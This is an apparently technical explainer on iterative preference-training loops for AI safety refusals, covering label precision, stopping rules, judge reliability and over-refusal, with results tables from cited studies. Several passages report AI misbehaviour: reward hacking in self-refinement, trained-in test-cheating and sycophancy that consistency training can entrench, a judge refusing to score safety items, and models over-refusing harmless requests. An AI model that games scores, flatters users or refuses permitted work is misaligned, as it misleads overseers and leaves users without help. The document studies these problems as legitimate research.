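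The margin combines two changes that a trainer needs to see separately, so the log-probabilities of the refusals and the harmful answers should each have their own curve. Even these describe only stored texts. At regular intervals, the trainer should also let the model answer new prompts freely, with the same sampling settings that users will get. The results so far suggest what different patterns may mean:

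| Pattern | Where it occurred | Possible cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers lose probability and the model complies more | Razin and colleagues | The answers in many pairs are too similar | Remove pairs of the same type, or add a supervised term |
| Refusals gain probability but free answers don't change | *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* | The model still starts by complying | Train longer, or do supervised training first |
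| Harm falls but perplexity jumps | Arif and colleagues, DPO alone | The model has moved away from fluent text | Do supervised training first |
| The margin is larger but new prompts get less safe answers | Zhao and colleagues, unequal pairs | Overfitting to the training pairs | Choose between runs by their free answers |

For the second pattern, the trainer can check the probability of the first few words of a refusal, given only the request. If that probability is low but rising steadily, more training may be enough. If it stays flat while the margin grows, the increase in the margin probably comes from later words.

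The free-answer test needs many prompts. A model that refuses none of 16 prompts could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 17%, but if it refuses none of 200, that limit drops to about 1.5%. The test should also include harmless prompts, and a person should read some of the answers that look like failures. In the Manacá project, a search for refusal wording flagged six answers to harmful prompts as non-refusals. When the researchers read them, they found that four were refusals in other words and only one was a real failure.

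A judge's refusals can leave gaps in test results, just as they can in training labels. The same project used Claude to score answers on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a general chat benchmark with six safety questions. Claude refused to score two of the six, whatever the answer was. The software left those two out of the average, so the safety score covered only four questions but appeared to cover all six. The researchers found the same error in all eight of the project's earlier reports. They recommend recording how often the judge refuses on each question. In the loop, a missing verdict should go to another judge or a person and never count as "safe".

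## Repeating the loop and deciding when to stop

The second training round starts from a model that already refuses most unsafe prompts. Harmful answers are now rare, but the labeller still flags some safe answers as harmful, so a larger share of the new pairs comes from labelling errors.

### What to renew in each round

In every round, the pseudocode collects new answers, labels and refusals and makes a new copy of the reference model, but it reuses the prompts. Developers can choose differently, and each choice has a cost:

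| Part of the loop | Cost of keeping it fixed | Cost of renewing it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Training suppresses answers that the policy no longer gives | The policy has to write 10,000 more answers |
| Labeller | The policy keeps the faults that the labeller misses | People have to label new answers to retrain it |
| Model that writes the refusals | Its wording grows less like the policy's own | A stricter policy may refuse where a useful answer was possible |
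| Reference model | Pairs that resemble earlier ones have little effect | Nothing ties the policy to the original model |
| Prompts | Harmful answers run out | Someone has to write and check new prompts |

Suppose the first round gave a pair a margin of 3 at $\beta$ = 0.1, which means it widened the gap in log-probability by 30. If the developer keeps the original reference model, the pair starts the second round with that margin, and its weight $w$ in the update is only 0.047. Replacing the reference with a new copy of the current model resets the margin to 0 and $w$ to 0.5, so the second round can widen the gap by another 30. Over five rounds, the total could reach 150. This makes later rounds more effective, but unwanted changes can also build up over the rounds.

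In the healthcare study, Nghiem and colleagues regenerated the answers and labels but had the untrained base model write the missing half of every pair. They expected the trained model to refuse more and more often, which would make it bad at producing the non-refusals their pairs also needed. A developer who wants only refusals has less reason to worry about this.

### The second round of the running example

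Suppose the first round cuts the share of harmful answers from 30% to 3%, and the labeller's error rates stay the same. The 10,000 new answers include 300 harmful ones, of which the labeller catches 270. It also flags 5% of the 9,700 safe answers, or 485. So 64% of the 755 flagged answers are safe, and most of the new pairs no longer contrast a refusal with a harmful answer.

Many of the 485 responses would already be refusals, since the prompts are all unsafe and the policy has just learned to refuse them. Rewriting these refusals gives pairs in which both responses refuse, and Razin and colleagues found that models trained mostly on such pairs refused less often.

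If $h$ is the share of harmful answers, $c$ the share of those that the labeller catches and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, then the label precision, or share of flags that are correct, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{c\,h}{c\,h + f\,(1-h)}$$

| Harmful answers | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
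| 3% | 270 | 485 | 36% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Precision falls below one half when $h$ drops below $f/(c+f)$, which is 5.3% for this labeller. A better labeller only delays this. If $f$ were 1%, most flags would still be wrong once fewer than 1.1% of the answers were harmful.

The assumption that error rates stay constant could be wrong in either direction. In the first round, the labeller missed 300 harmful answers. If these all involved a kind of harm it can't recognise, and training corrected everything else, the second round's 300 harmful answers would come from the same prompts. The labeller would catch none of them, and every flag would be wrong. But a labeller that rarely mistakes a refusal for a harmful answer would make fewer than 485 false flags, because refusals are now more common.

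### Ways to repair the labels

The table shows how several changes would affect the second round. The error rates are invented, so a developer would have to measure the real ones.

| Change | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 485 | 36% |
| A threshold that catches 70% of harmful answers and flags 1% of safe ones | 210 | 97 | 68% |
| A second labeller must agree, and its errors are independent | 243 | 24 | 91% |
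| A second labeller must agree, but it repeats half of the false flags | 243 | 243 | 50% |
| New prompts that draw harmful answers 15% of the time | 1,350 | 425 | 76% |

The second labeller adds little work because it reads only the 755 flagged answers, but it helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two guard models trained on similar data would probably make the same mistakes. People could also check the flagged answers, which would take less than 13 hours at one answer a minute.

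The two filters from earlier sections require even fewer resources. One drops flagged answers that already refuse, and the other drops flagged answers in which the policy's own feedback identifies no harm.

Only new prompts add harmful answers to learn from. The other changes leave at most 270 good pairs, and none recovers the harmful answers that the first labeller missed. If the developer can't improve the labels or find new prompts, stopping is better than training on 755 pairs that are mostly wrong.

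### Five rounds in the healthcare study

Nghiem and colleagues ran five rounds of training on the same medical prompts. Each round used KTO, which trains on single answers, followed by DPO. They chose which of the two versions to carry forward by scoring both on 1,000 validation prompts, with a weight of 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on the share of harmless prompts the model answered directly.

The table shows the versions carried forward when each model judged its own answers. It lists each version's safety score, from 0 to 1, followed by its over-refusal rate, which here includes undue caution. Both figures come from GPT-4o-mini, which was not used to train these models or choose between them.

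| Round | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Meditron-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67, 19% | 0.70, 19% | 0.78, 81% | 0.59, 17% |
| 2 | 0.65, 11% | 0.72, 19% | 0.78, 78% | 0.62, 14% |
| 3 | 0.67, 7% | 0.73, 17% | 0.82, 55% | 0.59, 17% |
| 4 | 0.76, 12% | 0.75, 25% | 0.82, 57% | 0.62, 22% |
| 5 | 0.81, 22% | 0.74, 28% | 0.82, 53% | 0.62, 18% |

Before training, the models' safety scores on a separate test set were between 0.56 and 0.63. Mistral-7B gained almost nothing after the second round. Llama-3.2-3B's safety did not improve for three rounds and then improved a great deal in the last two, so a developer who stopped after two flat rounds would have missed most of the gain. For Meditron-8B, the later rounds mainly undid part of the over-refusal that the first round had caused, though the model still refused or hedged on about half of the harmless prompts. Changes of a few points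 in over-refusal mean little, because only about 215 of the validation prompts were harmless.

Nghiem and colleagues write that KTO generally did better than DPO. But in 13 of these 20 rounds, the DPO version went forward because it had the higher score on their own selection measure, usually by 0.01 or less. So DPO helped more than they suggest, although it always built on KTO's output.

### Self-evaluation compared with outside judges

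The same study shows that a model's judgement of its own answers can be misleading. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B agreed moderately well with GPT-4o-mini when judging its own answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. The other three models agreed less, with values between 0.29 and 0.37.

These disagreements continued during training. Llama-3.1-8B's self-evaluation showed its over-refusal jumping from 21% in the second round to 70% in the third, but GPT-4o-mini's evaluation showed 19% and 17%. Mistral-7B had the opposite bias. Its self-evaluation never put over-refusal above 2%, while GPT-4o-mini's put it between 14% and 22%. A stopping rule based on self-evaluation would have stopped Llama-3.1-8B's training because of an increase that probably didn't happen, and would have missed Mistral-7B's over-refusal.

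The researchers then repeated the five rounds for Meditron-8B and Mistral-7B with Llama-3.2-3B as an outside judge. They used it once as it was and once after fine-tuning it on 4,000 of GPT-4o-mini's judgements. These are the results after the fifth round:

| Model | Judge during training | Safety score | Over-refusal, GPT-4o-mini | Over-refusal, training judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-8B | Itself | 0.82 | 53% | 41% |
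| Meditron-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 | 21% | 36% |
| Meditron-8B | Fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 46% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | Itself | 0.62 | 18% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 23% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 33% | 12% |

Meditron-8B over-refused much less with the ordinary Llama judge than with self-evaluation, but it was also less safe. For Mistral-7B, the fine-tuned judge gave the largest gain in safety but also the most over-refusal.

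That judge had matched GPT-4o-mini's labels on 86% of held-out answers, yet it missed most of the over-refusal that GPT-4o-mini found. For Meditron-8B, the difference between their over-refusal estimates grew from 28 percentage points in the first round to 37 in the fifth. This is probably because the judge had learned from answers the models gave before safety training, and the trained models answered differently. A labeller's error rates can therefore change as the policy changes, and a developer should measure them again in each round. GPT-4o-mini's own figures are also uncertain, since the researchers compared its labels with their own on only 200 answers.

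### Renewing the prompts

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) tested a loop called Self-MOA that also renews the prompts. They first removed the existing safety training from four chat models with one to two billion parameters, so that any safe behaviour had to come from the loop.

The loop starts from a pool of 12,400 unsafe prompts. In each of 15 sampling rounds, two helper models write new versions of 1,000 prompts from the pool, and the model being trained gives several answers to each. Llama Guard 3 scores the answers for safety, and another model scores them for helpfulness. Pairs of answers whose scores differ enough go into the training set. Once the set has about 1,000 pairs, the model trains on them with a form of DPO that takes both scores into account. Each of the four models went through five to eight of these training stages.

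The new prompts depend on the model's current faults. If a prompt gets at least one answer that the scorers rate as both unsafe and helpful, it becomes training data for the helper models and goes back into the pool. Saha and colleagues discard new prompts that are too similar to old ones, and keep sampling from the original pool so that the search doesn't narrow too quickly.

By automatic scores, the finished models were 41.2% safer on harmful prompts than at the start. They were also 17.1% safer than the same models trained on about 70,000 human-labelled examples, and Self-MOA used 6 to 11 times less data. Their helpfulness on safe prompts fell by 4.1%, about as much as it did after training on the human-labelled data.

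Human ratings give weaker support. Annotators rated answers to 30 prompts per model for safety, with 5 as the best score:

| Training | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after the reset | 2.10 | 2.97 | 2.43 | 2.77 |
| Human-labelled data | 2.13 | 3.67 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Self-MOA | 3.20 | 3.30 | 3.83 | 3.67 |

Self-MOA did better than the human-labelled data on two of the four models. Its overall advantage of 7.94% comes entirely from Gemma-2-2B, since the averages for the other three models are almost equal. Only one person rated each answer.

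Saha and colleagues didn't run the same loop with fixed prompts, so their results can't show how much the new prompts contributed. In Self-MOA, unlike the loop described here, both answers in a pair are ordinary samples and the model never rewrites anything. The researchers warn that results may differ for models that already have safety training. This warning applies to later rounds, which always start from such models.

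Other systems generate new prompts through self-play, in which one model tries to write prompts that elicit harmful answers and another learns to answer them safely. Both may start as copies of the same model. As the answering model improves, the prompt-writing model has to look for new weaknesses, which keeps the share of harmful answers from falling to almost zero. This would help label precision and also help find faults that a fixed set of prompts misses.

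But the writing model depends on the same labeller. If it learns from every prompt whose answer the labeller flags, 64% of those flags would be false at the precision of the running example's second round. The writing model would learn to write prompts whose answers the labeller wrongly flags, and the prompts themselves might no longer be harmful. Self-MOA partly guards against this by requiring two scorers to agree that an answer is both unsafe and helpful. A developer should also have people read some of the new prompts in each round.

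### When the writer and the judge share faults

An outside reward model supplies the loop's labels, but the policy still comments on and rewrites its own answers. Several experiments suggest what could go wrong, though none tested this exact loop.

Reward hacking happens when a model raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found that it can happen without any training. They gave 23 college application essays to GPT-3.5, which alternately scored and edited each essay, five times in all. Its scores rose far above those from human readers using the same written criteria, and the human scores fell towards the end.

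When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the gap was not simply due to GPT-3.5 being a poor judge. The gap became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. GPT-4 inflated its scores less. Other researchers described related effects at about the same time, but Pan and colleagues claim to be the first to show a judge's scores diverging from those of people applying the same criteria.

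Their experiment resembles the refinement steps within one training round, but it had no outside reward model and no safety task. The loop's final check should be less vulnerable because the reward model is given only the request and the new answer. A developer who uses a copy of the policy for this check should likewise leave the earlier drafts and comments out of its input. Several refinement steps could still produce a refusal that satisfies the policy's own comments but reads badly to people, so it makes sense to compare the first rewrite with the last.

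A weak model may not improve its answer even by its own standards. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *ARIES* that smaller models often refine their answers poorly and that repeated attempts can make the answers progressively worse. Ordinary DPO did not teach models to refine their answers well. The loop has the same limitation because it never trains the policy to criticise or rewrite, so a policy that improves in the first round will not necessarily write better refusals for the second.

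Zeng and colleagues train the skill directly. Their supervised loss rewards the model for giving a good answer to a plain request, and also for giving that answer when it sees the request together with a worse one:

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x,y_r,z)$$

Here $z$ is an instruction to improve the answer. It also lets the model discard the old answer and start again, which would suit a harmful answer that editing can't fix. A similar term is added to the DPO loss.

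After one round of training on its own refined answers, a version of Llama-3.1-8B beat a GPT-4 baseline in 32.7% of comparisons when it answered directly and in 50.2% when it could refine its answer. After the second round, it won 45.0% and 62.3%. These results come from AlpacaEval 2, which tests general chat and corrects for answer length, so they don't measure refusals. The method is otherwise fairly close to the loop, because it trains on pairs over several rounds and can use a reward model to select answers. It can also skip the reward model and always treat the last answer as better than the first, which would be dangerous in safety training if the last answer were still harmful.

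*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives the broadest warning. Consistency training trains a model to agree with itself, for example by using its own revised answers as training data. The researchers first gave open models a bad habit, such as cheating on tests of their work or agreeing with users' mistakes. They then applied seven consistency training methods to 108 of these models and measured whether the habit weakened or strengthened.

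Training reduced the cheating in 63% of runs, but it reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with mistakes, in only 25%. On average, training on self-refined answers increased sycophancy by 7.8 percentage points. Africa and Mani suggest that a habit survives if the model shows it in much the same way every time. Their sycophantic models gave rigid, repetitive praise, while the cheating took many forms.

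They also prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers strengthens a bad habit if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and that the effect grows with the number of answers. In the experiments, though, scores had little connection with the habits, and training on a single unselected answer often worked as well. Training on model-written text seems to have caused much of the change by itself.

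When Africa and Mani used a separate reward model to choose the answers, training still increased sycophancy while reducing cheating. This experiment is their closest match to the loop, but it used supervised training without rejected answers, and only on models they had given a bad habit. Ordinary chat training also seems to protect against this increase. Across the methods that train on the model's own answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed in the chat version.

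Their results on harmful requests are more directly relevant. The average StrongREJECT score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale of 0 to 1, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. That training wasn't meant to teach refusal, so the loop may not have this effect. But each round can change behaviour that the labeller doesn't measure, so the tests between rounds should cover more than the harm it labels.

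### A stopping rule

Nghiem and colleagues suggest stopping when gains in safety or over-refusal stay below a small threshold for several rounds. They add that even small gains can matter in medicine, and that results vary from round to round. Their rule can't detect a fall in label precision, so a fuller version would measure that too:

```
After training round k:
    H = share of held-out unsafe prompts that draw a harmful answer
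    O = share of held-out harmless prompts that the policy refuses
    If O is above the agreed limit:          reject P[k] and stop
    If H has not clearly fallen in 3 rounds: stop
    Collect and label the answers for round k+1
    Q = share of a sample of flagged answers that people find harmful
    If Q is below the agreed minimum:        repair the labels or stop
    Otherwise:                               train round k+1
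Return the accepted version with the lowest H
```

A different judge from the labeller should measure $H$, because the labeller would miss the same kinds of harm in the test that it missed when labelling. The limit of three rounds is a compromise. It would have avoided some useless training of Mistral-7B, but a shorter limit would have stopped training Llama-3.2-3B too early.

The sets also have to be large enough. With 2,000 unsafe prompts and a harm rate of 3%, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, so a fall to 2.5% could easily be due to chance. For $Q$, a sample of 200 flagged answers gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points when 80% of the flags are correct. Because the developer uses these prompts to choose between versions, the final test needs new prompts.

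If two versions differ in both harm and over-refusal, the choice between them depends on how much each matters. In the second round with the ordinary Llama judge, Meditron-8B's DPO version had a safety score of 0.79 and an over-refusal rate of 53%, compared with 0.69 and 26% for the KTO version. The DPO version is better overall only if safety gets more than 73% of the weight. Developers should set the weight before they see the results, and the right weight may differ between a tool for doctors and a public chatbot.

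No study has established how low label precision can fall before a round does more harm than good. Suppose a developer sets the minimum at 80%. In the running example, the first round passes with 89%, but the second fails with 36%. Adding an independent labeller raises the second round's precision to 91%, so it can go ahead with 267 pairs. That may be enough, since Gallego's jailbreak study used only 468 training prompts, although his model complied far more often at the start. If the second round cuts the share of harmful answers to 1%, the two labellers together would flag 81 harmful answers and about 25 safe ones. Precision would be 77%, and the loop would stop unless the developer found better labels or new prompts.

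## Keeping the model from refusing harmless requests

Every prompt in the basic loop is unsafe, and the chosen answer in almost every pair is a refusal. Training therefore never penalizes the model for refusing a harmless request, and a model that refused everything would fit the data almost perfectly. The reference model does little to prevent this, since DPO compares the policy with it only on the stored answers to unsafe prompts.

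### What DPO on unsafe prompts can cost

Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, measured over-refusal before and after a DPO step much like the loop's. They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B to reason about five written safety policies before answering. About half of the 9,000 training prompts were unsafe ones from BeaverTails, and the rest were general requests.

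The researchers then built preference pairs from another 3,000 BeaverTails prompts. The fine-tuned model wrote the chosen answers normally. It wrote the rejected answers after the researchers put a misleading belief in front of the prompt, which led it to reason badly about the policies and break them.

| Test | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to BeaverTails prompts | 96.00% | 97.04% |
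| Safe answers to unsafe prompts from real users (WildChat) | 85.95% | 94.22% |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks (StrongREJECT) | 94.04% | 94.91% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 91.84% | 80.67% |

DPO raised the share of harmless prompts that the model refused from about 8% to 19%. Before any of this safety training, the model had refused 1.2%.

The researchers also tried ordinary sampling, in which a guard model picked the safest and least safe of several answers. Safety reached 100%, but the share of harmless prompts answered fell as low as 51.82%. The fine-tuned model already followed the policies, so the two answers in a pair hardly differed. Razin and colleagues found that pairs of similar answers made their models refuse less, so it is hard to predict whether such pairs will raise or lower refusals. The guard model may have given its best scores to the answers that gave the least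 information, which would favour refusals over careful help.

Kumarage and colleagues did not repeat DPO with harmless prompts added, so the lack of them is only the likeliest cause of the over-refusal.

### Refusal triggers

An unsafe prompt is mostly made of harmless words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as customers. Training the model to refuse this request also links refusal to "can you help me" and "create a video". The paper calls such harmless cues refusal triggers.

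A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model refuses with probability $p$, and that its log-odds of refusing are a sum of three numbers:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c + h$$

Here $b$ is a general tendency to refuse, $c$ applies only if the prompt contains a trigger, and $h$ applies only if the prompt is harmful. If they start at −5, 0 and 3, a harmful prompt with a trigger has refusal log-odds of −2, so the model refuses it 12% of the time.

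Suppose training raises those log-odds to 4. All three numbers contribute equally to the sum, so the gradient raises each of them by 2, and harmless prompts become more likely to draw a refusal too. Adding harmless prompts to the training data can hold some of the numbers in place:

| Training data | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts with a trigger refused | Other harmless prompts refused |
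|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Refusals only | 98% | 27% | 4.7% |
| Refusals and ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 12% | 0.7% |
| Refusals and harmless prompts with triggers | 98% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Ordinary harmless prompts keep only $b$ fixed, so $c$ and $h$ each rise by 3. Harmless prompts with triggers keep both $b$ and $c$ fixed, so the entire increase comes from $h$.

Xue and colleagues tested the idea on an "uncensored" Llama-3-8B, a version that rarely refuses. GPT-4o rewrote each harmful training prompt to remove the harm and keep the rest. For example, a request for ways to steal documents from a locked filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. The researchers kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it.

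Supervised training on refusals alone raised the model's refusal rate on these close but harmless rewrites from 3.6% to 100%. The model also refused 96.4% of looser rewrites, which dropped triggers such as the filing cabinet, so it had come close to refusing everything. The triggers mattered more when answers to harmless prompts made up 80% of the training weight, with the model refusing 71.4% of the close rewrites and 45.4% of the loose ones.

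The researchers also compared the internal activity that different prompts produced in a Llama-2 model. Ordinary requests that the model refused produced activity more similar to that of the triggers than ordinary requests it answered did. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the triggers caused the refusals.

### Adding harmless prompts

The obvious remedy is to train on harmless prompts as well. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca with just 248 harmless prompts made from the triggers:

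| Share of prompts | Before training | With ordinary prompts | With trigger prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones refused (OR-Bench, hard set) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Unsafe prompts answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The trigger prompts worked far better, although refusals of harmless requests stayed well above their starting level. According to the paper's text, these refusals fell below that level, but its figures show they remained above it. The model also answered a few more unsafe prompts.

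Refusing 96% of school maths problems is odd for a model trained on 22,000 ordinary answers, and something else may have gone wrong in that run. The researchers also counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which can misjudge an answer. But the trigger prompts also helped in a separate reinforcement learning experiment, where neither version refused any maths problems. The model refused 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench set with ordinary prompts and 57.1% with trigger prompts. Safety fell more in this experiment, with the share of SORRY-Bench prompts answered rising from 8.2% to 25.3%.

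Looser versions of the trigger prompts were much less effective at reducing refusals of harmless requests. With these versions in the supervised training data, the model refused between 55% and 60% of the Koala requests instead of 21%.

The loop can include harmless prompts for which a helpful answer is chosen over a refusal, as in the multilingual study by Neuwinger and colleagues. For example, the earlier request about secretly reading a flatmate's messages could become "How can I leave my flatmate a message without waking her?" The chosen answer might suggest leaving a note on the kitchen table, while the rejected one might refuse, citing privacy.

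The developer can also use false flags. If a person finds, or the policy's own feedback indicates, that a flagged answer was safe and useful, the developer can reverse the pair instead of dropping it, making the original answer the chosen one and the needless refusal the rejected one. In the running example, up to 350 first-round pairs could be reversed this way.

A method that trains a reward model on its pairs, like the pipeline in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, needs the same balance. If the refusal were preferred in every pair, the reward model could learn to score refusals highly whatever the request, and the policy trained on those scores would then learn to refuse harmless requests too.

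### How many harmless pairs to use

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B each wrote a safety guideline from a few harmful and harmless examples, then revised it after checking their own mistakes. Each model then used its guideline to answer 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own answers but left the guideline out of the training data.

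The researchers then used DPO to train on 240 pairs built from the remaining mistakes. They marked a refusal as better than a harmful answer for harmful prompts, and an answer as better than a refusal for harmless prompts. They tried several mixtures of the two kinds of pairs, keeping the total at 240. An even split gave the best average of safety and willingness to answer for both models, and replacing harmless pairs with more harmful ones did not help.

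The results below come from WildJailbreak, whose harmless prompts imitate the style of jailbreaks:

| Model and stage | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 48.6% | 96.7% |
| Guideline in view, untrained | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| After fine-tuning, no guideline | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| After DPO, no guideline | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 52.4% | 96.2% |
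| Guideline in view, untrained | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| After fine-tuning, no guideline | 94.3% | 80.9% |
| After DPO, no guideline | 94.3% | 81.9% |

When shown the guideline, both models became much safer, with almost no increase in refusals of harmless prompts. The fine-tuning data came from models shown the guideline, and a filter had removed every refusal of a harmless prompt. Yet the fine-tuned models refused between 17% and 19% of the harmless test prompts. Over-refusal can therefore appear even when the training examples contain none and half of them are harmless.

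Adding more of the same data to the fine-tuning set raised safety to 98% or 99%, but the share of harmless prompts the model answered fell sharply once there were more than 150 to 200 examples of each kind. DPO then raised that share by only about one percentage point, which could be chance.

Measured over-refusal also depends on the test. On XSTest, the same trained models answered at least 95% of the harmless prompts, so a developer who used only that test would have seen almost no over-refusal.

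An even split is a reasonable starting point, but a study of 240 pairs can't establish the best ratio for larger sets. DPO with the multilingual study's ten-to-one mix reduced over-refusal. Most pairs in Lyu and Rahmani's label audit also favoured helpful answers, but the model they trained still refused many harmless prompts.

In the running example, an even split would add 2,700 harmless pairs to the first round. The second round has only 270 correct refusal pairs, so an even split there would leave only 270 harmless pairs to keep the model from refusing harmless requests. Keeping all 2,700 seems safer, even though harmless pairs would then outnumber refusal pairs ten to one, because over-refusal is probably the greater risk by that round.

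### Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately

Reinforcement learning on unsafe prompts can also push a model towards refusing everything. To prevent this, Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, mix in harmless prompts and reward helpful answers to them. Their main idea is to reward the model's reasoning on harmful prompts for exploring harmful ideas, and its final answer for being safe. They argue that models often decide to refuse first and then reason towards that decision. A model that has worked through the harmful reading of a request should be better at recognising when that reading is wrong.

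The researchers first gave every token the sum of the two rewards. The model's reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and its answers to those prompts became less helpful. They solved this by applying each reward only to its own part of the text. They also capped the reward for harmful reasoning at 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1.

The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a measure that combines safety under two jailbreak attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts from three test sets. A model trained only on the safety of its answers to harmful prompts, with the same harmless prompts mixed in, scored 0.892.

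This measure is a poor guide to balance, because it is a quadratic mean:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\frac{(\text{safety})^2 + (\text{compliance})^2}{2}}$$

A model that is always safe but refuses a fifth of harmless prompts gets a combined score of 0.906, slightly higher than the 0.900 for a model that reaches 90% on both safety and answering harmless prompts. A small difference in the combined score is therefore weak evidence of which model refuses less, and a developer should compare the two rates separately.

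The method also has no direct counterpart in DPO, which gives one training signal to a whole answer. Because the method deliberately produces harmful reasoning, it would be a risk in any product that shows users the reasoning.

### Changing the wording of the refusal

Another remedy changes the chosen answers instead of the prompts. A typical refusal has a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by reasons. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on each part separately and on both together.

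They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests. Only the form of the response changed between versions. Each cell in the table gives the share of prompts answered in two test sets. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and the harmless prompts that look harmful come from XSTest and OKTest.

| Model and training response | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts answered |
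|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, stock sentence only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasons only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Mistral-7B, stock sentence only | 5%, 1% | 56%, 53% |
| Mistral-7B, reasons only | 4%, 6% | 75%, 77% |
| Mistral-7B, both | 1%, 0% | 49%, 55% |

Removing the stock sentence led models to answer 19 to 32 percentage points more of the harmless prompts. It also led to a few more harmful answers, mainly on MaliciousInstruct. On four sets of jailbreaks and other harmful prompts, models trained on reasons alone were about as safe as those trained on both the stock sentence and the reasons.

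The reasons worked better when they named the request, as in "counterfeiting money is illegal" rather than "this kind of behavior is illegal". Llama answered 80% of the XSTest prompts after training on specific reasons, compared with 66% after training on generic ones. Li and colleagues similarly found that generic human-written refusals made Bilibili's chat model refuse too often.

Part of the over-refusal seems to come from training on any fixed opening, even one that isn't a refusal. When every set of reasons began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of the XSTest prompts, almost as few as with the stock refusal. Using fifteen different refusal sentences raised this to 55%, and moving a single stock sentence to the end of the response raised it to 60%. A model that has learned one opening for all unsafe prompts may select it at the first word, before using much of the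 information that distinguishes one request from another.

In a further test, the researchers added the stock sentence only to responses whose prompts contained a chosen word. The model then answered fewer harmless prompts containing that word. For "shoot", the share answered fell from 88% to 72%. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the sentence accompanied any of the other words, so much of the drop may not be specific to "money".

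A developer could apply these findings in the loop by changing the rewriting instruction to tell the policy to open with the specific problem in the request and leave out the apology. But Kim and Kim used supervised training, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison with DPO. A refusal made only of reasons also contains no phrase that a simple search can find, so the developer would need a judge to confirm that it refuses.

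### Giving part of the answer

Some requests have a harmless purpose and a harmful one, and the prompt doesn't reveal which the user has in mind. Someone who asks how thieves get into cars with keyless entry may own such a car or want to steal one. The table shows three possible answers, with invented scores between 0 and 1:

| Type of answer | Wording | Helpfulness | Safety | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
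| Refusal | Sorry, I can't help with that. | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Reasoned refusal | I won't explain how to get into a locked car, because that could help someone steal it. If you're locked out of your own, a locksmith can help. | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Safe completion | Thieves often relay the signal from a key inside the house to the car outside. A signal-blocking pouch for the key and a steering lock both make this harder. | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

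The last column follows the reward that *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes for OpenAI's GPT-5. In the reinforcement learning stage, one model scores how well an answer follows the safety policy and another scores how helpful it is. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a seriously harmful answer gets zero reward however useful it is. An answer can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering a good alternative.

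An earlier supervised stage teaches the model to answer harmless requests in full, to give general information without working details when a topic is restricted, and to decline with a reason and an alternative when it can't safely help at all.

OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. The old rule for illegal activity depended on whether the user seemed to want instructions, while the new one depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The new rule allows a broad overview of car thieves' methods but still requires a refusal when the user states a harmful aim.

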